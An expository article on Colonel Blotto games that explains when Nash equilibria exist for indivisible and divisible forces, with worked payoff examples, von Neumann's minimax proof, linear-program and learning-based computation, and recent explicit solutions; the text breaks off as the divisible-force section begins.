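# When Colonel Blotto games have a Nash equilibrium: indivisible and divisible soldiers compared

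## What is a Colonel Blotto game, and what counts as solving one?

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a limited force over several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The larger force on a battlefield wins it, and each player wants to win as much as possible in total. The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. In his version, as Young (1978) describes it in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, a defender has three points to hold against an aggressor of equal strength. The colonel appears in Gross and Wagner (1950), *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation in which Blotto and an unnamed enemy fight over a set of hills. The force need not be military. Examples in the survey by Paarporn and Marden (2026), *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, include computing power spread over websites under attack, a politician's campaign effort,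 and a firm's advertising in different regions.

A player who always divides their force the same way is usually easy to beat, so there is rarely a single best division. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Only some Blotto games have one. Whether soldiers can be split matters, because it determines whether a player chooses from a finite list of divisions or from a continuum, but it matters less than one might expect. Explaining why requires care about what "best" means when there are infinitely many options.

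### The rules

Call the players the maximiser and the minimiser. There are $n$ battlefields, and battlefield $i$ has a value $v_i > 0$ that is the same for both. The maximiser has a total force $A$ and the minimiser a total force $B$. An allocation is one division of a player's whole force over the battlefields: the maximiser picks amounts $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, none negative, that add up to $A$, and the minimiser picks $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ adding up to $B$. The classic rule is winner-takes-all. The larger force on a battlefield wins its whole value, however narrow the margin, and a tie splits the value equally. The maximiser's payoff is then

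$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, h(x_i, y_i), \qquad h(s,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > t,\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } s = t,\\ 0 & \text{if } s < t, \end{cases}$$

which is how Bichler and Ghosh (2026) write it in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*. Suppose three battlefields are worth 5, 3 and 2, the maximiser sends $(6, 4, 0)$ and the minimiser sends $(5, 4, 1)$. The maximiser wins the battlefield worth 5, ties on the one worth 3 and loses the one worth 2, for a payoff of 6.5. The minimiser collects the other 3.5.

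The two payoffs always add up to the total value of the battlefields, so whatever one player gains the other loses, and the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Gross and Wagner's memorandum makes the payoffs sum to exactly zero by giving Blotto $+v_i$ for a hill won, $-v_i$ for a hill lost and nothing for a tie. This payoff is twice the one above minus the total value ($2 \times 6.5 - 10 = 3$ in the example), and the change of scale doesn't affect either player's preferences. Letting players hold troops back also makes no difference. Bichler and Ghosh allow it, and point out that adding the unused force to any battlefield never lowers the payoff.

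Soldiers in a Colonel Blotto game can be indivisible or divisible. Indivisible soldiers go to battlefields in whole numbers, so each player has finitely many allocations. For example, a player can allocate ten soldiers to three battlefields in 66 ways, and a hundred soldiers in 5,151 ways. A divisible force can be split into any real amounts, so each player has infinitely many allocations. Borel considered both kinds, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024).

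Authors treat ties differently. Paarporn and Marden award every tie to one fixed player, for simplicity, and say that other conventions do not change the fundamental results much. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* credits the economist Brian Roberson with the more guarded remark that, with divisible forces, the tie rule often does not matter but may have to be changed for an equilibrium to exist. Roberson's claim is the safer one to rely on. From here on, tied players split the battlefield's value equally unless another rule is stated.

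### Fixed choices and random ones

A pure strategy is a single allocation. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, from which the player draws one. The two players draw independently, and each tries to maximize their own expected payoff.

Players randomise because an opponent who can predict an allocation can exploit it. Matching Pennies is a simple example. Two players each show one face of a coin, and one player wins a unit from the other if the faces match and loses a unit if they don't. A player who is certain to show a particular face loses to an opponent who predicts it. Choosing the face by tossing the coin gives an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does.

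Even though players can randomise, a strategy only needs to be tested against single allocations. Bichler and Ghosh note that the payoff from a mixed deviation is an average of the payoffs from pure ones, so if no single allocation improves a player's payoff, no mixture does either.

A game's description includes whether players may randomise. Even with the same battlefields and armies, a game in which each player must commit to an allocation is different from one in which each may choose a distribution over allocations, and one can have an equilibrium while the other has none. Let $X$ be the maximiser's set of strategies, pure or mixed, $Y$ the minimiser's, and $u(x,y)$ the payoff or expected payoff.

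### What a player can guarantee

Suppose the maximiser settles on a strategy $x$ and assumes the worst about the minimiser. The payoff can then fall as low as

$$g(x) = \inf_{y \in Y} u(x,y),$$

which is the guarantee of $x$. The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below, and the supremum is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Both exist for any bounded set of numbers, whereas a minimum or a maximum has to belong to the set, and an infinite set may have neither. On the other side, a minimiser who settles on $y$ can lose as much as

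$$c(y) = \sup_{x \in X} u(x,y),$$

the ceiling that $y$ puts on the maximiser's payoff. The maximiser would like a high guarantee and the minimiser a low ceiling, which gives two numbers:

$$\text{max-min value} = \sup_{x \in X} \inf_{y \in Y} u(x,y), \qquad \text{min-max value} = \inf_{y \in Y} \sup_{x \in X} u(x,y).$$

The max-min value is the most the maximiser can guarantee whatever the minimiser does. The min-max value is the least to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser. It never falls below the max-min value, in any game, because for every $x$ and $y$

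$$g(x) \le u(x,y) \le c(y).$$

No guarantee exceeds any ceiling, so the best guarantee is at most the lowest ceiling. In Matching Pennies, the best guarantee is $-1$ and the lowest ceiling is $1$ if the players cannot randomise, and both are $0$ if they can.

The max-min value is attained if some strategy $x^*$ has a guarantee equal to it, and we can then write it as $\max_x \inf_y u(x,y)$. Likewise, the min-max value is attained if some $y^*$ has a ceiling equal to it, and we can then write it as $\min_y \sup_x u(x,y)$. If every inner infimum and supremum is also attained, these become the textbook forms $\max_x \min_y u(x,y)$ and $\min_y \max_x u(x,y)$. All of this is automatic when players have finitely many pure strategies and do not randomise, because a finite list of numbers has a largest and a smallest member.

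Even a very simple game can lack an optimal strategy. In one example, the maximiser names a number that is at least 0 and below 1, and receives that amount from the minimiser, who has nothing to decide. The max-min value is 1, because the maximiser can guarantee amounts as close to 1 as they like, such as 0.9 or 0.99. But no number is the best choice, because the number halfway between it and 1 is larger and also allowed. Randomising doesn't help, because a random number that is always below 1 has an average below 1.

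Something of the kind does happen in Blotto games with divisible soldiers. Take three battlefields worth $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$, and give each player a force of 1. Suppose the minimiser always sends $\tfrac12$ to the big battlefield and cuts the remaining half between the two small ones at a uniformly random point. A maximiser who also sends exactly $\tfrac12$ to the big battlefield ties there and expects $\tfrac14$ from the small ones, for a total of $\tfrac12$. Sending less forfeits the big battlefield and brings in at most $\tfrac12$ from the others. Sending $\tfrac12 + \delta$, for some small positive $\delta$, wins the big battlefield outright and yields $\tfrac34 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$. So every reduction in $\delta$ helps, right up to the point where $\delta$ reaches zero and a third of the payoff vanishes. The maximiser has no best reply. Bichler and Ghosh define a player's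 possible gain from deviating with a supremum for exactly this reason: the payoff jumps at ties. (The example shows only that one particular strategy has no best reply. Whether the max-min value of a Blotto game can itself go unattained is a harder matter.)

### When guarantees make an equilibrium

A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game when

$$u(x, y^*) \le u(x^*, y^*) \le u(x^*, y) \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and } y \in Y.$$

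The left half means that the maximiser cannot gain by switching from $x^*$, and the right half means that the minimiser cannot gain by switching from $y^*$. The existence of an equilibrium can also be stated in terms of what each player can guarantee. A zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium if and only if its max-min and min-max values are equal and both are attained.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove a version of this in their lecture notes *Zero Sum Games*, but they assume that the relevant maxima and minima exist, and these may not exist when soldiers are divisible. The version needed here comes from *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* by Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025), which studies a wider family of Blotto games where each battlefield has its own small game. This version holds for any strategy sets and any payoff function, so it applies to both indivisible and divisible soldiers,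 and to both pure and mixed strategies.

Suppose the max-min and min-max values both equal $V$, and that $x^*$ attains the first and $y^*$ the second. Then $g(x^*) = c(y^*) = V$. The payoff $u(x^*, y^*)$ lies between $g(x^*)$ and $c(y^*)$, so it also equals $V$. If the maximiser switches to another $x$, the payoff against $y^*$ is at most the ceiling $c(y^*) = V$. If the minimiser switches to another $y$, the payoff against $x^*$ is at least the guarantee $g(x^*) = V$. Neither player gains by switching, so $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium.

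If $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium, the left half of the definition means that $u(x^*, y^*)$ is the largest payoff available against $y^*$, so $c(y^*) = u(x^*, y^*)$. The right half means that it is the smallest payoff possible against $x^*$, so $g(x^*) = u(x^*, y^*)$. The guarantee $g(x^*)$ therefore equals the ceiling $c(y^*)$. Since no guarantee exceeds any ceiling, no strategy of the maximiser has a guarantee above $c(y^*)$, and no strategy of the minimiser has a ceiling below $g(x^*)$. Hence $x^*$ attains the max-min value, $y^*$ attains the min-max value, and the two values are equal.

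The common number is the value of the game. Every equilibrium yields this value, so neither player can do better in one equilibrium than in another. Osborne and Rubinstein add that equilibria are interchangeable: if $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria, so are $(x,y')$ and $(x',y)$. The players therefore don't need to coordinate, because if each independently chooses a strategy with the best guarantee, the two strategies form an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in a Blotto game is useful in practice because it guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent, even one who plays badly.

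In the strict sense, solving a Blotto game means finding its value and, for each player, a strategy that attains it. A Nash equilibrium exists exactly when the max-min and min-max values are equal and some strategy attains each of them. Either condition can hold without the other, and Afiouni and colleagues warn in their proof against inferring an equilibrium from the equation $\sup_x \inf_y u = \inf_y \sup_x u$ alone. In the number-naming game, for example, both values are 1, since the minimiser has only one action and the payoff's supremum is 1. There is still no equilibrium, because whatever number the maximiser names, another would give a higher payoff.

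### Equal values without an equilibrium

When the two values are equal, the game still has approximate equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a stated small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching.

Let both values equal $V$. Since $V$ is the supremum of the guarantees, the maximiser has some strategy $x$ with $g(x) \ge V - \varepsilon/2$, and since it is the infimum of the ceilings, the minimiser has some $y$ with $c(y) \le V + \varepsilon/2$. Against $y$ the maximiser could gain at most $c(y) - u(x,y)$ by deviating. Against $x$ the minimiser could gain at most $u(x,y) - g(x)$. Add the two possible gains and the payoff cancels:

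$$\bigl[c(y) - u(x,y)\bigr] + \bigl[u(x,y) - g(x)\bigr] = c(y) - g(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

Neither gain is negative, so neither exceeds $\varepsilon$. Bichler and Ghosh use this identity to certify the strategies their algorithm produces, since it is enough to check that the two players' guarantees are nearly equal.

Conversely, if a game has an approximate equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the gap $c(y) - g(x)$ can be made arbitrarily small, so the max-min and min-max values must be equal. The two values are therefore equal exactly when the game has approximate equilibria of every accuracy. An exact equilibrium also requires strategies that attain this common value. In the number-naming game, naming 0.99 is an approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and someone who wants advice for a real contest may not care about the remaining 0.01. When the two values differ, the difference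 between them limits how accurate any approximate equilibrium can be.

### Three battlefields and no randomising

In Borel's own setting, two players each have a divisible force of 1 to allocate across three battlefields worth $\tfrac13$ each. Suppose each player commits to a single allocation.

Whatever allocation $x$ the maximiser chooses, the minimiser can win two of the three battlefields. The minimiser abandons a battlefield where the maximiser has sent troops, which frees exactly that many troops to outnumber the maximiser on the other two. For example, $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ wins two battlefields against both $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. That leaves the maximiser with $\tfrac13$. The minimiser cannot do better, because the armies are equal, so sending more troops than the maximiser to one battlefield means sending fewer to another. Either the two allocations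 are identical and every battlefield ties, or the maximiser wins at least one. Young likewise observes that in Borel's problem, ties aside, each side captures at least one point and at most two.

So every allocation guarantees the maximiser exactly $\tfrac13$, and the max-min value is $\tfrac13$. By symmetry, the maximiser's best reply to any allocation of the minimiser earns exactly $\tfrac23$, so the min-max value is $\tfrac23$. Since the two values differ, the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. We can also see this directly. The payoffs add up to 1, so at least one player is always getting less than $\tfrac23$, and that player can reach $\tfrac23$ by switching to a best reply.

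No pair of allocations is even close to an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain $\tfrac16$ or more by deviating. This is because the two players' possible gains always add up to $c(y) - g(x) = \tfrac13$. Identical allocations come closest to an equilibrium, since each player gets $\tfrac12$ and could get at most $\tfrac23$ by deviating.

In any winner-takes-all game without randomising, suprema and infima of the payoff are always attained because the payoff can take only finitely many values. Each battlefield yields all, half or none of its value, so with $n$ battlefields there are at most $3^n$ possible payoffs, even though there are infinitely many allocations. Once players may randomise, expected payoffs can vary continuously, so this argument no longer applies.

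Indivisible soldiers prevent this gap only when the armies are tiny. Suppose each player has three. The allocation $(1,1,1)$ guarantees $\tfrac12$, because the opponent would need two soldiers on each of two battlefields to win both, and has only three. By symmetry it also holds the opponent to $\tfrac12$, so $(1,1,1)$ against itself is an equilibrium in pure strategies. If each player has four soldiers, any allocation puts at least two on some battlefield. The opponent can abandon that battlefield and send one extra soldier to each of the others, so the values return to $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$. The same is true for every larger army.

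John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players can randomise. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) rederives this result. It applies to Blotto games with any finite number of indivisible soldiers. It does not cover the divisible version with three equal battlefields, but that game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player expects half the total value.

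## Why do indivisible soldiers guarantee an equilibrium when battlefield results are added up?

With indivisible soldiers, each player chooses from a finite list of allocations. To count the ways of sending $m$ soldiers to $n$ battlefields, picture the soldiers as a row of $m$ dots and cut the row into $n$ groups with $n-1$ bars, where a group may be empty. Every arrangement of dots and bars is a different allocation, so the number of allocations is

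$$\binom{m+n-1}{n-1}.$$

Two soldiers can be split between two battlefields in 3 ways, and three soldiers in 4, but the number grows fast as soldiers and battlefields are added. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* takes its title from an experiment by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, in which each player had 120 soldiers for six battlefields and therefore 234,531,275 possible allocations. Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires only that this number be finite.

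### From a finite table to an equilibrium

The game can be written as a table with a row for each allocation $x$ of the maximiser, a column for each allocation $y$ of the minimiser, and the payoff $u(x,y)$ in each cell. The maximiser's mixed strategy puts a probability $\sigma_x$ on each row, and the minimiser's puts a probability $\tau_y$ on each column. A standard proof of von Neumann's theorem starts with the minimiser.

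The ceiling $c(\tau)$ of a mixed strategy $\tau$ is the largest expected payoff of any row against $\tau$. It is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions of $\tau$, so it is continuous. Each $\tau$ is a finite list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the set of possible $\tau$ is closed and bounded. A continuous function on such a set has a smallest value, so some $\tau^*$ has the lowest ceiling, $V$.

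Now list the expected payoffs of all the rows against $\tau$ as a vector, and let $S$ be the set of vectors that the minimiser can produce in this way. No vector in $S$ has every entry below $V$, since its $\tau$ would then have a ceiling below $V$. So $S$ does not overlap the set $T$ of all vectors whose entries are all below $V$. Both sets are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, and a flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. In symbols, there are weights $\sigma_x$, not all zero, with

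$$\sum_x \sigma_x s_x \;\ge\; \sum_x \sigma_x t_x \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and } t \in T.$$

No weight is negative, because $T$ contains vectors with arbitrarily large negative entries in each position, and a negative weight would let the right-hand side grow without limit. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights form a mixed strategy $\sigma$ of the maximiser. Since $T$ contains vectors as close as we like to $(V, \dots, V)$, the left-hand side is at least $V$ for every $s$, so $\sigma$ guarantees $V$. The maximiser cannot guarantee more than the ceiling $V$, so the max-min and min-max values are equal, $\sigma$ and $\tau^*$ attain them, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

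The proof uses the finite number of allocations to show that the ceiling is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so the minimiser has a best strategy. Finiteness also makes the separating weights a finite list of numbers, which we can read as probabilities. With a continuum of allocations, jumps in the payoff can mean that no strategy attains the lowest ceiling, and the separating weights may not correspond to any probability distribution.

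### Three soldiers against two

Give the maximiser three soldiers and the minimiser two, with two battlefields worth $\tfrac12$ each. The maximiser's payoffs are:

| Maximiser \ Minimiser | (2,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(3,0)** | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **(2,1)** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| **(1,2)** | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| **(0,3)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In every cell, the maximiser, who has the larger army, wins one battlefield and either ties or loses the other, so the only question is how often the maximiser ties.

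There is no equilibrium without randomising, because the max-min value is $\tfrac12$ and the min-max value is $\tfrac34$. Every row contains a $\tfrac12$, so no single allocation guarantees the maximiser more than $\tfrac12$, and every column contains a $\tfrac34$, so no single allocation lets the minimiser guarantee a payoff below $\tfrac34$.

Suppose instead that the maximiser tosses a coin between $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The expected payoff is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac58$ against $(2,0)$, the same against $(0,2)$, and $\tfrac34$ against $(1,1)$, so the maximiser is guaranteed at least $\tfrac58$. If the minimiser tosses a coin between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, each of the maximiser's four allocations gets $\tfrac34$ against one and $\tfrac12$ against the other, so the maximiser can expect no more than $\tfrac58$. The two coin tosses therefore form an equilibrium,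 and the value of the game is $\tfrac58$.

The minimiser has no other optimal strategy. Putting probability $\beta$ on $(1,1)$ raises the payoff of the maximiser's coin toss to $\tfrac58 + \tfrac{\beta}{8}$, and playing $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ with unequal probabilities helps a maximiser who guesses which is more likely. The maximiser does have other optimal strategies. For example, choosing each of the four allocations with probability $\tfrac14$ also guarantees $\tfrac58$.

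### Why the tie rule does not affect existence

The proof doesn't depend on how the numbers in the table were calculated. If the maximiser won every tie in the small game, each $\tfrac34$ would become 1. The same two coin tosses would still be an equilibrium, and the value would rise to $\tfrac34$. If the minimiser won every tie, every cell would hold $\tfrac12$ and any pair of strategies would be an equilibrium. The tie rule can change the value and the best strategies, but an equilibrium exists under any tie rule.

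In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, a tied battlefield counted as lost for both players. The payoffs then no longer add up to a constant, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply, but John Nash's 1950 theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gives an explicit one. Each player draws a whole number $j$ from 0 to 40, all equally likely, and sends $j$ soldiers to three of the battlefields and $40-j$ to the other three. On any battlefield, every number from 0 to 40 then has the same probability, $\tfrac{1}{41}$, so a player who sends between 0 and 40 soldiers there has the same chance of a tie whatever the number. Each player expects to win $\tfrac{120}{41} \approx 2.93$ battlefields. The same strategies are also an equilibrium when ties are split, and each player then expects to win 3.

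### When each battlefield is itself a game

Real contests are rarely decided by numbers alone. Afiouni and colleagues give the example of a political party that divides its money between states, and each state then decides how to spend its share. In their model, the players first allocate soldiers without seeing each other's allocations, then play a separate zero-sum game with finitely many actions on each battlefield. If the maximiser has $k$ soldiers on battlefield $i$ and plays action $a$, while the minimiser has $l$ soldiers there and plays $b$, the payoff is $u_i(a,b,k,l)$. The classic game is the special case in which each player has one action per battlefield and the larger force wins. Under the sum objective, the total payoff is the sum of the expected battlefield payoffs.

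A strategy now has two parts: a probability distribution over allocations and a rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on how many soldiers the player has sent to the battlefield. The payoff multiplies probabilities from the two parts, so it is not linear in a player's strategy described this way. This looks like an obstacle because minimax theorems usually need each player's choices to combine by simple averaging.

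The way around it is to describe a strategy by different numbers. Let $p_{i,k,a}$ be the probability that the maximiser sends $k$ soldiers to battlefield $i$ and plays $a$ there, and define $q_{i,l,b}$ likewise for the minimiser. The players draw independently, so the total payoff is

$$U = \sum_i \sum_{k,a} \sum_{l,b} p_{i,k,a}\, q_{i,l,b}\, u_i(a,b,k,l).$$

The expected payoff is linear in $p$ for a fixed $q$, and linear in $q$ for a fixed $p$. This is because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. Sending more soldiers to one battlefield leaves fewer for the rest, but this limits only which $p$ are possible and doesn't change the expected payoff from a given $p$ and $q$. The possible $p$ form a closed, bounded and convex set, as do the possible $q$. Afiouni and colleagues therefore use Maurice Sion's theorem, which extends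 von Neumann's to payoffs like this one, to show that the game with indivisible soldiers always has an equilibrium.

Finiteness alone also guarantees an equilibrium. A complete plan consists of an allocation and an action for every battlefield and every possible number of soldiers there. Each player has finitely many such plans, so the game is a very large payoff table and von Neumann's theorem applies. Any mixture of complete plans determines probabilities $p_{i,k,a}$, and a two-part strategy with the same probabilities earns the same payoff. This equivalence relies on adding up the battlefield results and can fail when only the worst battlefield counts.

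Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game* that two battlefields are enough to reproduce any finite zero-sum game if the battlefield payoffs can be anything. A player with $r-1$ soldiers can divide them between two battlefields in $r$ ways, so each allocation can stand for one of the player's $r$ strategies in the original game.

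### Finding the equilibrium with a linear program

For a small table, we can find the maximiser's best strategy by choosing probabilities that make the guarantee as large as possible, subject to no column giving an expected payoff below it. This is a linear program, meaning that we maximise a linear expression under linear constraints, and such problems can be solved efficiently. With 120 soldiers and six battlefields, however, the program would have 234 million probabilities and as many constraints.

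Since payoffs depend only on the numbers $p_{i,k,a}$, most of this information is unnecessary. AmirMahdi Ahmadinejad and co-authors were the first to use this for Blotto games. They recorded only the probability of each number of soldiers on each battlefield, and showed how to find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of soldiers and battlefields. Their linear program still had exponentially many constraints, which they handled with the ellipsoid method, which is important in theory but slow in practice. According to Behnezhad and colleagues, the running time grows as $N^{12}n^4$ for $N$ soldiers and $n$ battlefields, which makes the algorithm practically impossible to run.

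Behnezhad and colleagues avoided the exponentially many constraints by representing each allocation as a route through layers of points. Each layer is a stage of the allocation, and each point is labelled with the number of soldiers still unassigned. A player with four soldiers and three battlefields starts at 4. Sending three soldiers to the first battlefield leads to the point labelled 1 in the next layer, sending one to the second leads to 0, and sending none to the third leads to 0 again. Every route from the starting point to 0 in the last layer is an allocation, and this one is $(3,1,0)$.

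A mixed strategy then becomes a flow of one unit through the network, where the amount in each link is the probability that the player's route uses it. The only constraints are that no amount is negative and that as much flows out of each intermediate point as flows in. Any such flow can be split into routes with probabilities attached, so it corresponds to at least one mixed strategy. In the example, the probability of sending two soldiers to the second battlefield is the total flow in the links from 4 to 2, from 3 to 1 and from 2 to 0 at that stage. The game with 120 soldiers and six battlefields has 234 million allocations, but its network has only 29,766 links.

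Afiouni and colleagues extend the network to battlefield games. At each battlefield, and for each number of soldiers, they divide the flow among the player's actions, which gives the numbers $p_{i,k,a}$. It remains to express the maximiser's guarantee by linear constraints, and the minimiser's best reply is also a route. Against a given $p$, sending $l$ soldiers to battlefield $i$ concedes some expected payoff there, and the minimiser looks for the route that concedes least in total. Let $w_i(l)$ stand for the payoff conceded on battlefield $i$, and $D_i(r)$ for the least that the minimiser must concede on the battlefields after $i$ with $r$ soldiers left. If the minimiser has $B$ soldiers, the program is to maximise $D_0(B)$ subject to

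$$\begin{aligned}
w_i(l) &\le \sum_{k,a} p_{i,k,a}\, u_i(a,b,k,l) && \text{for every } i,\ l \text{ and action } b,\\
D_{i-1}(r) &\le w_i(r-s) + D_i(s) && \text{for every link from } r \text{ to } s,\\
D_n(0) &= 0,
\end{aligned}$$

where $p$ comes from a flow through the maximiser's network. The first line lets the minimiser choose the best action on each battlefield, and the second lets the minimiser choose the best route. The largest possible $D_0(B)$ is the value of the game, and the minimiser's optimal strategy comes from the dual program, the matching minimisation problem that every linear program has.

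The number of constraints in Behnezhad and colleagues' linear program for the classic game grows as $N^2n$, which is a lot when armies are large. They prove that no linear program describing the optimal strategies can have fewer, apart from a constant factor. Bichler and Ghosh note that the exact algorithms take time polynomial in the number of soldiers, whereas a sampling and learning method by Beaglehole and co-authors finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the logarithm of that number.

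Afiouni and colleagues compared the linear program with their own learning method on games with indivisible soldiers. Battlefield $i$ has a value proportional to $i$, and a player with $k$ soldiers there beats an opponent with $l$ with probability $k/(k+l)$. Each player may also double the stakes on a battlefield, and the stakes quadruple if both do. They solved the linear program with the commercial solver Gurobi. The learning method simulates repeated play by both sides, shifts probability towards choices that would have done better in earlier rounds, and averages the strategies. It stops when the gap between ceiling and guarantee falls below 0.002.

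| Battlefields | Soldiers of the two players | Linear program | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 and 50 | 91 s | 0.02 s |
| 35 | 125 and 70 | 4,800 s | 121 s |
| 40 | 150 and 100 | 5,400 s | 525 s |
| 50 | 200 and 100 | none after 26,000 s | 9,500 s |

The learning method was faster throughout, though it finds only an approximate equilibrium. In the largest game it took a little over two and a half hours, while the linear program had produced no answer after seven hours. On large games, Gurobi sometimes ran out of memory or had numerical problems. The 0.02 seconds in the first row is somewhat doubtful, because the paper gives the sizes of the two players' strategy descriptions in that game as 85 and 49, but a network for 100 soldiers and 30 battlefields has over 144,000 links.

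### An equilibrium without a formula

An equilibrium can be guaranteed to exist and still be hard to find. The linear program finds one in zero-sum Blotto games. When the two players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, but *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) shows that finding even a good approximation is PPAD-hard. This holds even with only two players, two battlefields and payoffs that take at most four levels as a player sends more soldiers. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as difficult as any of them.

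They also found that the tie rule, though irrelevant to whether an equilibrium exists, can affect how hard it is to find one. Suppose several players compete and each values the battlefields differently. If everyone tied for the largest force receives the battlefield's full value, an efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium in pure strategies. If they split the value equally, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with as few as five players.

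Computing the solution to one game at a time does not give a general formula. For indivisible soldiers and battlefields of equal value, Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games* (2008) made the main advance by finding optimal strategies for every game between equal armies, including the case of seven soldiers and three battlefields that Borel considered in 1921. By symmetry each player must expect half the total value, so the difficulty was to find strategies that guarantee it.

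When the number of soldiers is a multiple $mn$ of the number of battlefields, an optimal strategy makes every number from 0 to $2m$ equally likely on each battlefield. Against such an opponent, sending $s \le 2m$ soldiers wins a battlefield with probability $\tfrac{s}{2m+1}$ and ties with probability $\tfrac{1}{2m+1}$, for an expected share of

$$\frac{s+\tfrac12}{2m+1}.$$

Each extra soldier on a battlefield adds the same amount, up to $2m$ soldiers, so it doesn't matter how the soldiers are divided within that limit. The total over all $n$ battlefields is $\tfrac{mn + n/2}{2m+1} = \tfrac n2$, or half the battlefields. Any soldiers beyond $2m$ on a battlefield are wasted.

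The player must still produce these distributions with allocations that always use exactly $mn$ soldiers. For three soldiers on three battlefields, choosing $(0,1,2)$, $(1,2,0)$ or $(2,0,1)$ with equal probability produces them. This is an equilibrium strategy, and the same game also has a pure equilibrium in which both players choose $(1,1,1)$. A game can have very many equilibria. When the number of battlefields is even and divides the number of soldiers, *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* shows that any allocation sending at most $2m$ soldiers to each battlefield occurs in some equilibrium.

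Hart got these results by first solving a simpler contest, the General Lotto game, in which a player's soldiers need to match the budget only on average. The solution gives a distribution for a single battlefield. If the player can combine copies of that distribution into allocations that meet the budget every time, those allocations form an optimal strategy for the Blotto game. Hart also applied this method to unequal armies, but only when they are close in size. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) extended it to much larger differences.

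One of Dziubiński's formulas covers a stronger player whose $A$ soldiers are a multiple of the number of battlefields, with $A$ and $n$ both odd or both even. If the weaker player has $B \ge \tfrac{2A}{n} - 2$ soldiers, the stronger player's share of the total value is

$$1 - \frac{B}{2A}.$$

Suppose one player has nine soldiers, the other has six, and there are three battlefields. The stronger player chooses $(1,3,5)$, $(3,5,1)$ or $(5,1,3)$ with equal probability, so each battlefield is equally likely to get 1, 3 or 5 soldiers. If the weaker player sends $l \le 6$ soldiers to a battlefield, their expected share of it is $\tfrac l6$, whether $l$ is odd or even, because a tie counts as half a win. The weaker player's six soldiers therefore win one battlefield on average, however they are divided. The weaker player can guarantee this average by sending all six to a random battlefield half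 the time, and otherwise sending four to one random battlefield and two to another. The stronger player's share is therefore $\tfrac23$, as in the formula.

The parity condition comes from the odd numbers. An allocation that puts an odd number of soldiers on every battlefield uses an odd total if $n$ is odd and an even total if $n$ is even. When $A$ is not a multiple of $n$, the weaker player can exploit the uneven division. If $R$ is the remainder when we divide $A$ by $n$, and $B$ is even with $2\lfloor A/n \rfloor \le B \le n\lfloor A/n \rfloor$, where $\lfloor A/n \rfloor$ is $A/n$ rounded down, the stronger player's share falls to

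$$1 - \frac{B}{2A}\left(1 + \frac{R(n-R)}{(A-R)(A+n-R)}\right).$$

With three soldiers against two on two battlefields, $R = 1$ and the formula gives $1 - \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac98 = \tfrac58$, which matches the table. In these games, the weaker player's best distribution in the General Lotto game contains only even numbers. A player with an odd number of soldiers can't use it, because at least one battlefield must receive an odd number. Dziubiński added that restriction to the General Lotto game and solved it again for odd armies.

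Some gaps remain. For a stronger player with 22 soldiers on five battlefields, the position after Dziubiński's paper is:

| Weaker player's soldiers | General solution |
|---|---|
| 21 or 22 | Hart |
| 8 to 20 | Dziubiński |
| 5 to 7 | open |
| 4 | Dziubiński |
| 1 to 3 | trivial: four soldiers on every battlefield win everything |

Dziubiński also lists six games with three battlefields that the new formulas do not cover. The smallest, with seven soldiers against five, still has an equilibrium. Its payoff table has only 36 rows and 21 columns, so a computer can find an equilibrium with a linear program.

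## How was the winner-takes-all game solved for divisible forces?

When forces are divisible, each player has a continuum of allocations, and von Neumann's theorem no longer applies. The classic way to prove that this version has an equilibrium is to construct one. It is enough to find a strategy that guarantees the maximiser some number $V$ and a strategy for the opponent that holds the maximiser to the same $V$.

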